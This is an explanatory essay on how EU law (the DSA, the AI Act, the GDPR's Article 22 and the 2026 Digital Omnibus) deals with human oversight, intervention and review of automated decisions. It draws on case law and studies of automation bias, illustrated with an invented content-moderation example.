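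It is unclear which complaint rules apply to copyright removals. The Copyright Directive requires a complaint procedure with human review but gives few details. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain and requires platforms to reverse wrong decisions. Quintais and Schwemer argued in 2022, when the DSA was still a draft, that its rules should apply wherever the Directive is silent or leaves member states discretion. The Commission had told a Council working party that the DSA's rules on notices and complaints would not apply to services covered by Article 17 of the Directive.

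Quintais and Schwemer have the better argument. A complaint procedure hardly weakens copyright, because the platform has already taken the work down by the time the complaint arrives. It would also be odd if the parodist had weaker rights over the song than over the written parody. Article 2(4)(b) of the adopted DSA leaves copyright law unaffected, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright and the Meta-Regulation of Intermediary Services and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that companies have to respect both regimes, but neither point settles whether one regime fills the gaps in the other.

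The United States has longer experience with such rights, which Goldman and Schwemer examine in *How the DMCA Anticipated the DSA's Due Process Obligations* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a user can ask a service to restore content it removed after a copyright complaint, and the service can do so without extra liability. But the service does not have to tell the user about the complaint or this option, or grant the request. Users can also sue people who send abusive takedown notices, but since a 2004 appeals court ruling they have had to show that the sender did not believe the notice was justified. They almost never have that evidence at the start of a lawsuit.

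The DSA fixes some of these defects by making explanations and complaint procedures compulsory. Goldman and Schwemer doubt this will be enough. Companies will provide the procedures as cheaply as they can, because handling a complaint may cost more than the user is worth to them. Some may stop hosting users' content altogether, and the costs are harder for start-ups to bear than for established companies. If complaints get only a cheap and hurried review, getting the first decision right matters even more, which strengthens Schwemer's case for focusing on decision quality.

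They also question whether procedural duties designed for governments suit private companies, which have less power over people, and warn that enforcing these duties may be hard to distinguish from censorship. Goldman, in *New Essay Comparing "Due Process" Approaches in the DMCA and DSA*, more bluntly calls the current disregard for the line between governments and private actors "misguided". The worry about censorship would also apply to a legal limit on error rates, because a regulator enforcing it would have to decide which posts the platform should have left up.

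## What can human involvement in automated decisions achieve?

A complaint procedure helps the parodist only if the person handling the complaint notices what the classifier got wrong. EU law relies on people in this way far beyond social media. In *Legal AI Systems in the EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini (2021) asked which software for courts and lawyers the draft AI Act would treat as high-risk, and what people would then have to do.

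### Who has to watch a high-risk system?

The draft AI Act defined AI so broadly that hardly any program seemed to fall outside the definition. It covered machine learning, handwritten rules, statistical methods and search techniques. The adopted definition is narrower, because a system must infer how to produce its outputs, and recital 12 excludes programs that only execute rules written by people.

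The high-risk category for courts was narrow even in the draft. It covered systems meant to help courts research and interpret both the facts and the law, and apply the law to a case. Read literally, the draft required a system to do all of these things, and Schwemer and his co-authors suspected that no such system existed yet. A program that only searches case law would probably have fallen outside the category, although they saw an argument for including it, since biased search results can influence a judgment. Contract-review tools for law firms were clearly not covered.

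The provider had a large influence on a system's risk category. The category depended on the system's intended purpose, which the draft took from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider marketed a search tool only to law firms and a judge used it anyway, the tool would probably not have become high-risk.

The adopted Act limits this freedom in Article 25, under which a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Article 6(3) extends the freedom by letting a provider conclude that a system in a listed category poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider has to document that assessment before selling the system.

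Draft Article 14 required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively. An overseer had to be able to understand the system's capacities fully, interpret its output correctly, override a result and stop the system. Overseers also had to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Schwemer and colleagues noticed that this duty applied only to providers. Draft Article 29 required users, now called deployers, to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. The instructions could call for human oversight, but no provision clearly required users to assign anyone to do it.

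They also compared the draft with an earlier, leaked version, which let an overseer decide not to use the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission dropped those words, which would have been useful to an employee who has to justify every departure from the software's result and therefore has a reason to agree with it.

Article 14 of the adopted Act still concerns design, but it now requires a proper rather than a full understanding of the system's relevant capacities, which is more realistic. Article 26(2) closes the main gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers what this duty means for courts. A court may assign oversight to the judges who use the system, who then decide for each output whether to follow, disregard or override it.

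The invented platform has no such duty for its classifier, because content moderation is not on the high-risk list.

### Four ways to involve people

Schwemer and Koivisto compare the AI Act with the GDPR and the DSA in a 2025 article on Verfassungsblog. They distinguish three roles for people and add a fourth category, legal limits on what may be automated.

| Form | When a person acts | What that person can change |
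|---|---|---|
| Oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | While the system is in use | A single output, or whether the system keeps running |
| Intervention (GDPR, Article 22) | When an automated decision seriously affects someone | The decision about that individual |
| Review (DSA, Article 20) | After a complaint | The moderation decision in dispute |
| Limits on automation (for example AI Act, Article 5) | Before anyone uses the system, when lawmakers set the limit | Whether software may do the task at all |

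An employee overseeing the platform's classifier could notice a surge in deleted satire during an election campaign and raise the classifier's threshold. This would help every parodist, including those who never complain. The AI Act does not require such oversight here, but a very large platform might choose it to reduce risks under the DSA.

Human intervention matters more if the platform's software suspends the parodist's account. Losing one joke would hardly be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but a suspension that cuts off someone's income might be.

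Review begins when the parodist complains about the deletion. The politician who reported the threat can use the same procedure if the platform decided to leave it up. Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Schwemer and Koivisto take this to require a human case handler. A platform could try to satisfy this wording by having a program draft every answer and a supervisor approve hundreds of them an hour.

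The DSA does not stop the platform from automating its first decision. Schwemer and Koivisto draw on earlier work by Quintais and others to argue that a duty of human review implies that everything before the review may be automated. The Court's ruling on upload filters limits automation only indirectly, by excluding filters that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content.

Schwemer and Koivisto mainly criticize EU law for treating human judgment as a safeguard without establishing when it works. The AI Act gives overseers almost superhuman tasks, and people who do not understand a complex system may simply approve its results. The GDPR leaves unclear whether a person who intervenes makes a decision more legitimate by correcting it or merely by being there. Under the DSA, human review comes after the platform has removed the post. They see a naive trust in people behind these rules,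 since human flaws are at least familiar. This trust can protect bad practices because humans carry them out, and hide improvements that well-designed software would bring.

They propose that lawmakers consider common definitions of oversight, intervention and review for all three laws. Rules for particular sectors could then use the same definitions. They leave open whether, when, where and how humans should be involved, and think lawmakers could agree on the vocabulary before settling those questions. They also wonder whether vocabulary is only part of the problem, because it may be difficult for modern law to regulate non-human entities without human intermediaries.

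Baum and Laux (2026) share this diagnosis in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call the usual terms "vexingly ambiguous" and sort human involvement by its causal role. A person's contribution is constitutive if the decision cannot be made without it, and corrective if the person can only stop or change what the system does. The distinction shows the weakness in Article 20, which describes a review in the language of supervision.

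Shared definitions would help there, but they cannot be as neutral as Schwemer and Koivisto suggest. If the three laws defined review as a fresh examination by a person who sees the post, has time to consider its context and can reverse the decision, that would settle much of the argument about how humans should be involved. Platforms would oppose the definition for that reason. If the definition were vague enough to avoid the argument, the supervisor would still be approving hundreds of decisions an hour.

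### When a recommendation is already a decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might therefore try to avoid it by having an employee confirm each result. Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, token gestures do not count as human involvement. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

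Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, find no basis for this test in the guidance's interpretation of the article, and think it adds another ambiguous step. They suggest looking for the decision earlier in the process. A process can contain several decisions, so a score calculated by software may be one even if a person makes the final choice. The score falls under Article 22 if it has legal or similarly significant effects itself, though the human choice stays outside the article.

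They argue partly from the text of the GDPR, which does not define "decision" and says in recital 71 that the term may include a "measure". They also argue from the article's purpose that it would be absurd if a company could escape the rule by adding a person whose involvement makes no difference.

Davis and Schwemer argue that the word "solely" applies to each stage of the process separately, in reply to the obvious objection that their reading deprives it of meaning. Their argument is convincing for a credit score, which can harm a person's prospects before any bank employee sees it. It is harder to apply to their own example, LEGALESE, a search tool that could help an official decide on a welfare benefit by finding similar past cases. A list of precedents is not obviously an assessment of the applicant, although a misleading list could determine the result.

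The EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. The agency argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency would not have to explain its score as a decision and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated it. The Court also read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

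The judgment confirms Davis and Schwemer's central claim. They also hoped to replace the question of whether human involvement was meaningful with the question of how seriously the automated stage affects a person. Under the judgment, however, a court still has to examine what a lender's employees did with a score to find out whether the lender draws strongly on it. The law firm Fieldfisher accordingly still sees meaningful human involvement as a reasonable way to avoid Article 22 in some cases, though often an impractical or expensive one.

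The same reasoning can apply to platforms. Davis and Schwemer cite 2023 rulings in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to automated processing that preceded the dismissal of Uber and Ola drivers. If the invented platform's software scored accounts for suspension and a moderator almost always confirmed the result with a click, the score could count as the decision when the account holder earns a living from videos. The platform would then need one of Article 22's exceptions: necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent. If it relied on the contract or on consent, it would also have to let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

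### Do people catch the errors?

Experiments give Schwemer and Koivisto's doubts considerable support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it, so it is risky to rely on the "competence" that Article 26 requires.

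Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the AI Act's concerns in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the study found that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. Article 14 can secure a button for overriding the system, but the button does not solve that problem.

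Human involvement is more likely to help when people know something the software does not. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become much stronger, so a routine human check probably makes results worse in more tasks than it did then. A moderator who knows local politics may still recognise a parody that the classifier misses, but is unlikely to improve on software that detects copies of known spam.

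YouTube provided a rough test of human review in 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers out of the office and the company relied more on software. From April to June it removed about 11.4 million videos, compared with 6.1 million in the previous quarter. The share of appealed removals that it reversed rose from about 25% to 50%. Reviewers had apparently been preventing many wrongful removals. But YouTube had also chosen to accept more mistaken removals in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, so having fewer reviewers does not explain the whole increase.

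Ineffective oversight can also do harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* considers whether it might lead people to trust a system more than they should. A bank or platform may find it easier to defend a poor system if it can point to an employee who approves the results. The company could test whether that employee improves the results by mixing cases with known answers into the normal workload and counting the errors the employee catches and the correct results they overturn. None of the three laws clearly requires such a test for moderators, although the DSA requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they employ and what qualifications those moderators have.

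### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A human reviewer may be worth keeping even if they do not improve accuracy, and the best reasons are accountability and dignity. The Commission was already concerned about accountability in 1992, when it was preparing the predecessor of Article 22. In a passage that Davis and Schwemer quote, it feared that officials would give too much weight to a machine's seemingly objective result, each "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The company is legally responsible whether or not it employs a reviewer, but a person who has to put their name to a suspension can be questioned about it and can tell the company that its rule does not fit the case.

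The argument from dignity concerns how an institution treats the individual. Few people would accept a criminal conviction by software merely because its error rate matched that of judges. A defendant can reasonably want a hearing before someone who understands what prison means. Someone who could lose a home, a welfare benefit or a livelihood has a similar claim, though someone whose spam comment is deleted hardly does.

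Both arguments hold only if the person has enough time, information and power to depart from the software's result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of someone who just clicks "confirm" a "moral crumple zone", because that person takes the blame for a system they barely control. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, who studies how public authorities use AI in areas from border control to taxation, regards a human in the loop as more a starting point than a solution.

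If people decide less accurately than software, the additional errors also harm someone. Offering a human hearing on request reduces that harm, because those who prefer the automated result can keep it. This works well for a suspended account holder, but less well when two people's interests conflict, as when a reviewer restores a post that really was a threat and the politician suffers for it. For serious decisions, a sensible arrangement would be to let the best available method decide first, give the affected person access to a human with real authority, and measure that human's errors too.

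### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Schwemer and Koivisto published their proposal in September 2025, when the EU was preparing to simplify its digital laws, which they saw as an opportunity to reconsider the rules on human involvement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, does not include their proposal. It leaves Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act unchanged and contains no shared definitions of oversight, intervention or review.

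Its most important effect on human oversight is to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system for years without appointing the trained overseer that Article 26 requires.

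The Omnibus also weakened the rule on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have competence and training. The change matters more for the invented platform's moderators because Article 26 does not cover them.

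Two smaller changes could have opposite effects on how consistent the rules on human involvement are. New Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit requirements for certain regulated products, including those on human oversight, if sector-specific law protects people at least as well. This could make the rules more varied, whereas Schwemer and Koivisto wanted a common basis. The Commission must now also cover Article 26 in the guidelines it has to write on the AI Act. These could explain what authority and support an overseer needs, and how a deployer should check that oversight works. The guidelines cannot define review for the DSA or intervention for the GDPR, but other regulators could copy their wording.

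Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while Schwemer and Koivisto worry that its human safeguards may be empty. The delay resolves neither complaint. Schwemer returned to the reform in 2026. His staff page at BI Norwegian Business School lists an article in the Norwegian newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* on the changes to the AI Act, and *The Oslo Submission on the Digital Omnibus and the Digital Fitness Check*, which he wrote with nine others.

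A separate omnibus on data and privacy was still going through the legislative process in early July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's proposal would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR and allow a company to rely on the exception for contracts even where a human could have made the decision.
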